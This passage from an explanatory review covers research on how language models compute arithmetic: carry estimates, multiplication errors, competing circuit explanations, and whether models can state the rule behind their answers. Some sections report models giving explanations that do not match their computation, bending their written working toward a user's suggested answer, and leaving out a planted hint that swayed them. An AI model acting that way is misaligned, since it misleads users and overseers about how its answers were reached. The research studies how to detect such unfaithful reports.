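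The number of neurons also varies widely, from 28 in one layer to 1.5% or 60% of every layer. Much of this variation comes from how researchers select them. Nikankin and colleagues picked neurons that change the answer, while the digit groups include any neuron whose activity depends on a digit, whether or not it affects the answer.

The accounts also differ on carries. If Llama 3 8B combined an estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, then with an estimate near 578 and a new last digit of 2 it should answer 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is. Baeumel and colleagues found that answers without the carry, such as 572, gained more than answers with it. But their result is an average over 200 pairs of sums, and in some of those the closest number is the one without the carry. Sorting the pairs by distance would be a fairer test.

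All these accounts rest on a narrow set of cases. Most of the models are open and have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the experiments include only questions the model answered correctly. Addition gets the most attention, and the numbers have at most three digits. Llama 3 would need more than one token to write an answer like 3,018 or 15,499,287, so a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 couldn't do the same job there. The network would also have to keep track of which part of the answer it was writing.

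## Do behavioural and internal accounts agree, and can either settle the matter?

A claim about how a model calculates is easier to believe when the model's mistakes and its internal values both support it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence from the model Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers, told it to write only the answer, and analysed each answer up to its first wrong digit.

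### Carries as a noisy estimate

The model writes a sum from left to right, so to get a digit right it needs the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. Wen and colleagues express what those columns contribute as a single number, the carry potential, Φ. If the next column to the right adds up to r1, the one after it to r2, and so on, then

Φ = r1/10 + r2/100 + r3/1,000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding Φ down gives the carry into the hundreds column, 1. Adding this to the hundreds column, 1 + 3 + 1, gives the correct hundreds digit, 6.

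The noise model assumes that the network has only an imprecise estimate of Φ and rounds that down instead. The errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If d is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the risk that the estimate falls below the whole number just under Φ, and the second is the risk that it reaches the next one up. With σ = 0.05, the value that fitted Qwen3-4B best, the formula gives these error rates:

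| Φ | Predicted rate of wrong carries |
|---|---|
| 1.51 | practically 0% |
| 1.90 | 2% |
| 1.96 | 21% |
| 1.99 | 42% |
| 2.04 | 21% |

The measured error rates followed this pattern, rising steeply near 1 and 2 and reaching their lowest about halfway between whole numbers. The fitted curve accounted for 80% of their variation (R² = 0.80). It covers only off-by-one errors, but these made up 93% of the errors at the fifth digit, the position Wen and colleagues studied most closely. The best-fitting σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B produced similar curves.

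A fixed slip rate predicts equally many wrong carries in the two sums compared earlier, 10,477 + 7,424 = 17,901 and 10,477 + 7,522 = 17,999. The noise model predicts different rates, because Φ for the thousands digit is 0.901 in the first sum and 0.999 in the second. If σ were 0.05 here too, the noise model would predict a wrong carry 2.4% of the time in the first and 49% in the second.

Another procedure, adding the next two columns exactly and ignoring the rest, could produce nearly the same curve. With three numbers, the ignored columns contribute less than 0.03 to Φ, so they change the carry only when Φ is just above a whole number. But ignoring them can only make the carry too small. Qwen3-4B's carries were sometimes too large, which counts against this procedure, though not against a version that guesses what the remaining columns contribute.

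### Does the inside of the model match?

Wen and colleagues looked for Φ inside the model by plotting its running states in two dimensions. They took each state after the last layer, just before the model chose the fifth digit. The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit, each with separate strands for carries of 0, 1 and 2. States whose columns had the same total before adding the carry formed a path across the clusters. For example, if the column adds up to 1, the path runs from the digit 1 (no carry) through 2 (a carry of 1) to 3 (a carry of 2). Φ rose smoothly along each path, and most wrong answers lay in the gaps between clusters.

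Flattening can create patterns that aren't in the data, so Wen and colleagues measured distances between the original 2,560-value states. They found the same order, except on paths that would have to go from the digit 9 to the digit 0.

They also pushed some states along a path to see when the digit changed. A correct 5 with Φ = 2.36 needed a push of about −0.5 to become a 4, while a wrong 5 with Φ = 1.96 needed only −0.1. This is weaker evidence for the noise model than it looks, because only the choice of digit remains after the last layer, and any digit chosen by a narrow margin will flip easily, whatever made the margin narrow. The smooth order of Φ along the paths supports the noise model more specifically.

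In the last test, Wen and colleagues tried to correct the model's errors. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column's own total from the final state, and another to estimate Φ. Software replaced the model's digit if no value of Φ within 0.1 of the estimate gave a carry that could explain it. Suppose the column's total ends in 3 and the model is about to write 5. If the estimate of Φ is 1.62, the carry has to be 1, so the software writes 4. If the estimate is 1.96, the carry could be 1 or 2, so the 5 stays.

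This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It fixed only 30% of the wrong digits, partly because it leaves the closest cases alone, where the model errs most. In a version without the 0.1 tolerance, using the true carry instead of the estimated one raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. The carry is therefore the weaker part of the calculation, as assumed in the noise model.

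However, a probe that read the correct digit from the same state, without assuming anything about carries, reached 89.13%. The correction test is good evidence that the final state holds better information than the digit the model writes, but much weaker evidence for this particular account of carries.

"Noise" is also a slightly misleading name, because the model always picked its most probable token and so would repeat the same mistake on the same sum. Instead, σ measures the combined effect of everything the account leaves out. The noise model can predict how often sums near a boundary will fail, but not which ones will.

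The account also doesn't explain how the network arrives at its estimate. Column totals and Φ become readable quite suddenly around layer 24 of 36, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the full circuit. The account may also be limited in scope. Among small transformers trained only on addition, a partly trained one had the same error pattern and continuous paths, but in a fully trained one the clusters had mostly separated. A continuous estimate of the carry may therefore be typical of models that are still imperfect at addition.

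### Multiplication errors follow a different pattern

Multiplying on paper also involves carries, so the noise model might apply there too. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in *Close enough?* by giving five small models 16,991 multiplications, including every product of two two-digit numbers. They calculated Φ from the columns of long multiplication. For 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162 and the units column contains 81, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01.

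Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products didn't cluster near whole numbers. The best-fitting noise curve had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than their average would. This doesn't rule out noisy carries, because Φ depends on the method of multiplication, and a network that doesn't use the columns of long multiplication may not need to estimate it. The models also differed from those that Wen and colleagues tested on addition.

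Bolton and colleagues did find a pattern in the errors, though. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was usually odd if the correct digit was odd, and even if it was even. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, such a model is more likely to answer 1,672 than 1,682. Of the nine possible wrong digits, four have the right parity, so random errors would preserve parity 44.4% of the time. The table gives the results for all five models:

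| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma were at chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate to show the effect. Low accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits on these still had the right parity. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemma, like Qwen, writes one digit per token.

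Qwen3.5-2B's errors looked more like addition errors in columns further to the left. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of the wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column, 85% were.

Bolton and colleagues propose that the network tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, and they connect this to the circular representations described earlier. They haven't looked inside the models, so this is still a hypothesis. It also needs refining, because a circular representation of the whole answer with period 2 gives the parity of the last digit, not the tens digit.

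The network could preserve the parity of the tens digit in at least two ways. It might track that parity separately, or it might track the remainder when the whole answer is divided by 4. For example, 1,692 is divisible by 4, and every multiple of 4 that ends in 2 has an odd tens digit. If the network tracks the remainder, the parity of the tens digit should flip when the units digit is off by 2, because 1,684 is divisible by 4 but 1,694 isn't. If it tracks the parity separately, the parity should stay the same. One could check this in the existing answers before examining the model's internals.

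### Two networks that answer every question alike

Errors can't distinguish two networks that make none. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023; a different group from Zhou and colleagues, who developed SoLiS) studied small transformers that add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one that gave every token the same fixed attention. Both answered all 3,481 possible questions correctly, so they have the same function and the same recovered rule.

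Like GPT-J, both networks represent numbers as points on circles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock face, the two proposed methods work like this:

- **Clock.** The network adds the angles of the two numbers. Starting at 12 and moving on by 4 hours ends at 4.
- **Pizza.** The network finds the point midway between the two numbers. For 12 and 4, this point lies on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 4, such as 1 and 3. The line therefore gives the answer.

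The pizza method has a weakness when two numbers are opposite each other, as 5 and 11 are, because their midpoint is the centre of the face, which lies on every line. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that opposite numbers on one circle are closer together on another.

This weakness affects the scores that a network gives to possible answers, even when the highest score goes to the right one. For one circle, with w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a possible answer c to a + b are:

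- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer's score is always 1 with the clock. With the pizza, on a 12-hour face, it is 0.87 when adding 1 and 3, 0.5 when adding 12 and 4, and 0 when adding 5 and 11.

Zhong and colleagues found three differences between their two networks:

| Test | Fixed attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
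| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the effects of small changes to the two inputs' representations | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy after removing all but three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the pizza network was only 32.8% accurate and failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

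A user could run the score test without access to the model's weights, but would need to see the scores of all possible answers, not only the chosen ones. "Behavioural evidence" can therefore be more or less detailed.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether these are two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, they reanalysed the two original networks and trained hundreds more. They grouped neurons that use the same circle and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both original networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza method uses. Neurons in the "clock" network were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which had been thought to distinguish the pizza method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues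 conclude that both types of network use the same algorithm and that the pure clock doesn't arise naturally in training.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as versions of a more general procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each circle in the networks narrows down the answer in a similar way.

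The two networks' scores depend on a − b to different degrees, as Zhong and colleagues measured, and the new analyses don't change that. The disagreement is over whether this difference makes them two algorithms or two variants of one, which depends partly on how much detail an algorithm's description should include. The networks can differ in their trigonometric formulas but are the same when described in terms of combined remainders.

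There may be other solutions as well, since only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained represented the numbers on circles.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Different expressions can fit the same anchor answers, and different internal explanations can similarly fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit.

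In one approach, researchers looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

In the other approach, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These give the same answers but use different intermediate results. They chose two algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate results. They counted a match as perfect only if replacing those neurons' values with values from another input changed the network's output exactly as the same replacement changed the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

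The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, but the ambiguity remained.

Wrong explanations survive unusually easily on XOR because it has only four combinations of inputs (plus a little noise), which gives each explanation few chances to fail. Similarly, many expressions fit a single group of anchor numbers. Arithmetic allows far more tests, but larger networks also have far more possible circuits. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that researchers would have to show why the problem goes away.

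### Do circuits make the model's mistakes?

Brown and VanLehn accepted a diagnosis of a pupil's fault only if it reproduced the pupil's exact wrong answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, applied a similar standard to circuits. In their main task, the model is given a text such as one in which Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone, and it has to continue with "Sara". GPT-2 Small, an early language model, ranked the wrong name above the right one in 884 of 100,000 such texts.

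Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known circuit that other researchers had built by hand and circuits from three automatic methods. They replaced everything outside each circuit with average values and checked how often the circuit chose the same name as the full model:

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
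| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, yet it solved about 85% of the examples that the model got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gives the correct answer whenever it doesn't repeat the model's mistake. The circuit is a good account of how to do the task, but it leaves out most of what makes this model fail.

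The model's lower confidence in its errors does not seem to explain why the hand-built circuit reproduces so few of them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally unsure, the circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. On multiple-choice science questions, however, the same comparison narrowed the gap.

Adding 63 attention outputs at particular positions to the hand-built circuit recovered at least some of the missing mistakes. On new examples, the circuit's agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors.

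One of the missing influences was the object in the story. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information about the object with information about a snack, the enlarged circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The object doesn't affect who receives it, so a circuit built to explain correct answers could easily omit its influence.

Zhang and colleagues also tested subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B, with answers between 0 and 99. The model got 56 of 1,000 test questions wrong. Across circuits of different sizes, the average faithfulness was 0.995 and the average distance from a perfect score of 1 was 0.004. These averages are weak evidence about the errors, because about half the weight in each comes from circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the model's connections. The name task also shows that a circuit can have high faithfulness but poor agreement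 on errors.

Even a direct measurement would be imprecise with only 56 errors. If a circuit reproduced half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Only 20 of the errors could be paired with correct answers on which the model was equally unsure. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because its test set contained only seven errors.

The same test applies to the heuristics and digit circuits described earlier, because much of the evidence for them comes from questions that models answered correctly. A fair test would need harder calculations, on which the model makes hundreds of mistakes but still gets most answers right.

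### Replies to the ambiguity

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two circuits both predict when a model will fail and how to correct it, an engineer may not care which one is real. But this reply only works if the predictions are good, and on the name task most circuits predicted the model's failures badly.

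A preference for simplicity helps less with circuits than it did with expressions. The smallest circuit isn't necessarily the right one, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Many of the rival explanations may also be the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This gives a principled way to merge explanations that differ only in wording. It doesn't remove the ambiguity in the XOR network, though, because two algorithms can both fit one network and still not be equivalent, if some other network fits only one of them.

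Sun and Toneva also developed a test of whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. If a network's internal representations are at least as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

The similarity score was first tested on transformers with known algorithms. These came from six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 variants of each. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted its elements. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting procedure with a counting one averaged 0.01. The score can therefore measure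 partial similarity, which suits cases like the clock and the pizza better than a yes-or-no answer.

On the name task, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged only 0.13, against 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of a model lay outside its circuit. If the circuit omits something that matters, as the one for GPT-2 Small does, some variants may not share the original model's interpretation.

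They stress that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction. This makes uniqueness easier to assess, because we can ask whether the evidence singles out one explanation at a stated level of detail. For example, we may be able to establish that the network estimates the carry even if we can't identify the exact set of neurons that does so.

### Comparing the two approaches

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, compare this research with behavioural evaluation and discuss how the two can work together. For arithmetic, the main differences are these:

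| | Recovering a rule from answers | Inspecting the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Questions and replies (scores for possible answers help) | Weights, or internal values that one can read and change |
| Range of inputs | Any question one can afford to ask, including word problems and long numbers | Mostly short calculations in a fixed format |
| What one learns | Which expression fits the answers, and which procedures the errors count against | What information the model holds, where it is, and whether it affects the answer |
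| Typical failure | Mistaking a rule that fits for the mechanism | Mistaking one of several fitting circuits for the only one, or explaining successes but not errors |
| How it checks the other approach | Tests whether a circuit gives the model's exact answers to new questions, including wrong ones | Tests whether a quantity in a proposed procedure exists inside the model and changes its answers |

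Neither behavioural nor internal evidence can prove that only one mechanism is possible, but using them in turn can rule out more explanations than either can alone. Suppose a model's errors suggest that it estimates carries. A researcher would first test it on new sums for which an estimate and a fixed slip rate predict different errors, as with 17,901 and 17,999. If the errors match the estimate, the researcher would look for it in layers well before the last, change it there, and check whether the model makes the specific error that the new value predicts.

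If changing the supposed estimate has no effect on the model's answers, the noise curve may summarise the errors well without describing their cause. If the change has the expected effect but the proposed circuit, run on its own, answers correctly where the model fails, the circuit is missing part of the cause.

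## Can one simply ask the model for its rule?

Instead of using anchor numbers, a user could ask the model for its rule directly. If the user asks it to "Write an equation for this problem", software can evaluate the resulting formula and compare it with the model's answers. The user could also ask "How did you get your answer?", but the model's description of a process that has already finished is much harder to check.

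### Formulas for problems in letters

Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, gave a version of GPT-3 150 school word problems twice, once with numbers and once with letters in their place. The model answered the first version with a number and the second with a formula, such as w − x − y. Gaur and Saunshi then filled in the original numbers and checked whether the formula gave the model's own numeric answer. These are the results when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which made 68.9% of the numeric answers correct:

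| How the model came to write the formula | Correct formulas | Formulas that agree with the numeric answer |
|---|---|---|
| From the problem in letters alone | 64.2% | 51.2% |
| After seeing the numeric problem and its own reply | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| The same, with an extra prompt if the two disagreed | 71.7% | 74% |

A correct formula always agrees with a correct number, so in the first row the model got both right on at most 51.2% of the problems. It solved at least 17.7% only with numbers and at least 13% only with letters. If success on the two versions were independent, the model would still get both right 44% of the time, so the two were fairly loosely connected.

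Some of the disagreement comes from the software that picked the formula out of a longer reply, a step that Gaur and Saunshi acknowledge still has faults. The choice of letters also mattered, although it doesn't change the problem. Only 58.4% of the formulas were correct with i, j, k and l instead of w, x, y and z.

The higher agreement in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra prompt included an instruction to copy the model's numeric answer. Given the inputs 10 and 7 and the answer 3, a model can write x1 − x2 regardless of how it arrived at 3. Gaur and Saunshi point out that asking only for the formula and computing the number with a calculator can even produce perfect agreement. But the model then gives no numeric answer of its own for the formula to explain.

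*MathPrompter* (2023) decides whether to trust a formula by checking that it agrees with a second one. It replaces the numbers in a problem with letters and has the model write both an algebraic expression and a short Python function. Software evaluates the two on several sets of random numbers, and substitutes the original numbers only if the results match. Unlike with anchor numbers, the model never answers a question about the random numbers, so the check only compares the two formulas. A model that misreads "how many more" the same way both times will write x1 + x2 twice and pass.

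Evaluating two formulas on random numbers is also a good way to tell whether they are equivalent. Gaur and Saunshi compared each formula with the correct one on 20 random sets of values. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge formulas written in letters. It agreed with human judgments on 94% of 120 samples, but it accepted 12y where the correct formula was (12/x)y. Substituting any x other than 1 and any nonzero y would have shown the difference.

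### Why programs replaced anchor numbers

SoLiS takes the plan from the model and leaves the arithmetic to software. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, did the same by asking for a Python program and running it. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

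| What Codex wrote | Original numbers | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Steps in words, then the answer | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| A program | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Gao and colleagues also compared Codex's written steps for 25 problems in both versions. The steps were nearly identical in 16 cases, so large numbers mostly caused errors in the calculation, not in the plan.

On MultiArith, programs written by Codex solved 99.2% of the problems, compared with 80.0% for SoLiS with GPT-3. The comparison isn't fair, because Codex was a different model and had worked examples in its prompt. The difference in effort is clearer, since SoLiS needed ten groups per problem and a program takes one call. A program can also use a maximum, an average or the 60 minutes in an hour without anyone first adding these to a candidate class.

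Equations are another option. *Exploring Equation as a Better Intermediate Meaning Representation for Numerical Reasoning*, by Wang, Dou and colleagues, uses a problem in which Alice has twice as much candy as Bob, and David would have 18 candies, three times as many as Bob, if he took two more. A model can write this as three equations to solve together, as a program that calculates David's candy, then Bob's and then Alice's, or as the single expression 2 × (18 − 2 + 2)/3. Each form gives 12 candies for Alice.

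Equations follow the wording most closely, but earlier work had found that models wrote them less accurately than they wrote programs. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model writes "david_candy = david_candy + 2", which works as an instruction in a program but has no solution as an equation. They suspect that models saw few systems of equations in training, though they couldn't check this. To improve accuracy, they removed the final question and broke the rest of the problem into short statements before asking for equations. This method beat the best earlier single-attempt methods by 2.2 percentage points on GSM8K.

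In the candy problem, the same model can write the same function in three forms with different intermediate steps, depending on the prompt and its training. The form it writes is therefore poor evidence of the steps it takes when it answers without writing anything else.

### Does the model use the equation it can write?

Even if a model writes a correct equation, it may not have used that rule to produce its single-pass answer. Writing the equation and writing the answer are separate tasks, and a model can misread the story in one but not the other.

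Cheng and colleagues have the best evidence that the two are connected. They ran Llama 3 8B on a problem in letters whose answer was x − y, and copied its internal state into a run on a problem that called for 5 + 3. When the copied state came from layers 13 to 15, the answer 2 became more likely relative to 8 and eventually overtook it, as if the model were subtracting 3 from 5. The first problem contained no numbers, so the copied state can't have contained the answer 2. The swap also worked between stories with different wording, and for multiplication and division.

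On these problems, the formula and the single-pass answer seem to share an internal representation of the operation. But Cheng and colleagues used only problems with one or two steps, because models often fail longer ones in a single pass. The longer problems are where a correct formula is most likely to differ from the rule behind the answer.

### Asking how the model got its answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explains its answer to 36 + 59 by describing how to carry the 1, but this doesn't match the two computational paths that researchers found inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this happens because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to develop its own internal method of calculating. Training rewards both skills without requiring the explanation to match the calculation.

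This finding comes from one sum in one model. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, so a carry could still exist outside the traced steps. Still, the finding clearly shows a model giving a plausible description that doesn't match what the researchers could see.

The working that the model writes before its answer can also mislead. In another example, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate in its head, by 5. When the user mentioned having got 4, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, changing the suggestion didn't affect the result. Anyone can run this test without access to the model's weights, by changing something that the stated working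 doesn't use and checking whether the working stays the same.

### Training models to describe themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to make self-descriptions more accurate by training on them. They kept one copy of a model fixed and trained another copy to answer questions about it. In one task, the trained copy had to predict how activation patching would change the output. In another, it had to predict whether the model would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if they removed a hint, and to what. Li and colleagues got the correct replies by running the experiments. This is how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right:

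| Predictor | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the true figure was about half.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But results on a third task, describing what kind of text activates an internal feature, suggest that a model may only need to be similar to the one it describes. Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100 when describing the features of its close relative Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as a trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

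None of the three tasks involved arithmetic. One could train a model to predict, for example, how its answer to 347 + 231 would change if someone replaced the activations of its units-digit neurons with those from another sum. That would teach it to predict the results of particular experiments, which is useful but narrower than knowing its own method. Training it on descriptions of whole circuits would teach it whichever circuit the researchers had chosen from the many that fit. Li and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would still need more rigorous checks.

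### When is an explanation based on the computation?

A self-description can also be accurate by luck. A model that adds in columns would probably describe carrying the 1, but so would any model trained on enough textbooks. To claim that a model reports its own computation, one has to show that the computation influenced the report.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies what evidence this would take, using multiple-choice questions with a known influence on the answer. A sentence before each question says that an expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, two of them mentioned the expert in less than 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%.

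Leaving the expert's opinion out of the explanation doesn't show whether the opinion influenced it. The model may have generated its reasons from the answer alone, or the opinion may have shaped them without being mentioned. Examining the model's internals doesn't necessarily settle the question either, because information can be present in the model, and changing it can alter the output, without the model using it the way a researcher supposes.

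Two of Eftekharizadeh's results show how easily this can go wrong. In the first, copying internal states from the moment of decision into the run that produces the explanation shifted the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194. States from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so almost any inserted state would have had a similar effect, and the first shift is not good evidence of a real link. In the second, a direction in the internal values of Llama 3.2 3B tracked the expert's choice very closely, and editing the values along it affected the explanation, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

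Eftekharizadeh therefore asks for a control intervention that differs from the real one, as far as possible, only in the information in question. None of the three main models passed this test. A fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. The explanations could still have used the expert's opinion through a route that the experiments didn't test.

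For a model that describes carrying the 1, this standard would require finding the carry inside the model and changing it while the model writes its explanation. The explanation would have to change to match the new carry, and change more than it does after an equally large edit unrelated to carrying.

### Which method does a model prefer to describe?

Instead of asking a model for its method, one can measure how readily it would begin to describe each of several methods. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, did this for three ways of multiplying:

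- **Columns:** multiply digit by digit and carry, as taught in school.
- **Decomposition:** split one number, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36.
- **Rounding:** use a nearby round number and correct the result, as in 49 × 51 = 50² − 1.

After each problem, they added a short opening such as "Columnar: start with the ones digits" and calculated its loss, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A lower loss means that the model finds the opening more natural. They subtracted the loss of a neutral opening, so a negative score means that the model found the method's opening more natural than the neutral one:

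| Opening | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | −0.51 | +1.47 |
| Rounding | −0.44 | +1.88 |
| Columns | −0.44 | +2.34 |

Decomposition scored best in both models. Its margin was slight in the smaller model, where decomposition would be only about twice as likely as columns for openings of ten tokens. In the larger model the margin was much wider, but all three methods scored worse than the neutral text.

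The probe also ranks openings that the model would hardly ever write unprompted. Even the decomposition openings had a loss of about 7 in the smaller model, or a typical probability of 0.1% per token.

The preference barely depended on the problem. Balter and colleagues designed each problem to favour one method, such as rounding for 49 × 51 or decomposition for 47 × 60. The opening with the lowest loss matched that method for 34.0% of problems in the smaller model and 28.5% in the larger, about as often as a random choice among the three methods would. The match rate should be much higher if a model picked its method to suit the numbers and the openings reflected that choice.

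Balter and colleagues also trained small add-ons to make the models use a particular method. Across 432 comparisons in the smaller model, this made 113 correct answers wrong and one wrong answer correct. They take this as a sign that the models are better at choosing methods for themselves. However, an add-on that taught only the format of written working also did much more harm than good, so the damage may have little to do with the method. Balter and colleagues state that the probe measures how compatible a description is with the model's expectations and doesn't read out its internal algorithm.

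### Testing a stated rule with substituted numbers

After a model states a rule, anchor numbers can still show whether its answers follow that rule. The user substitutes new numbers, calculates what the rule predicts, and asks the model for single-pass answers. Each question should go into a new conversation without the formula. Otherwise, the answers may match the rule only because the model read the formula and applied it.

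Consider Janet's ducks again, some of whose eggs are smaller than usual. Suppose the model correctly states the rule as (laid − eaten − baked) × price, but deducts the small eggs when it answers at once:

| Laid | Eaten | Baked | Price | Small | Stated rule predicts | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 3 | $2 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | $3 | 2 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | $1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

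The answers are too low by 8, 6 and 3, in each case the number of small eggs times the price. Arithmetic slips are unlikely to produce that pattern. The test works only because the number of small eggs also changes. A stated rule also predicts which numbers don't affect the answer, and the user should test that prediction too.

Testing a stated rule takes far fewer calls than recovering one from scratch. There is only one candidate, and because the model stated it before giving the answers, every answer serves as a held-out test. The rule can also be one that SoLiS could never return. For example, if a model states that it picks the longest of a player's touchdown runs, a few questions with the runs in different orders will show whether it does.

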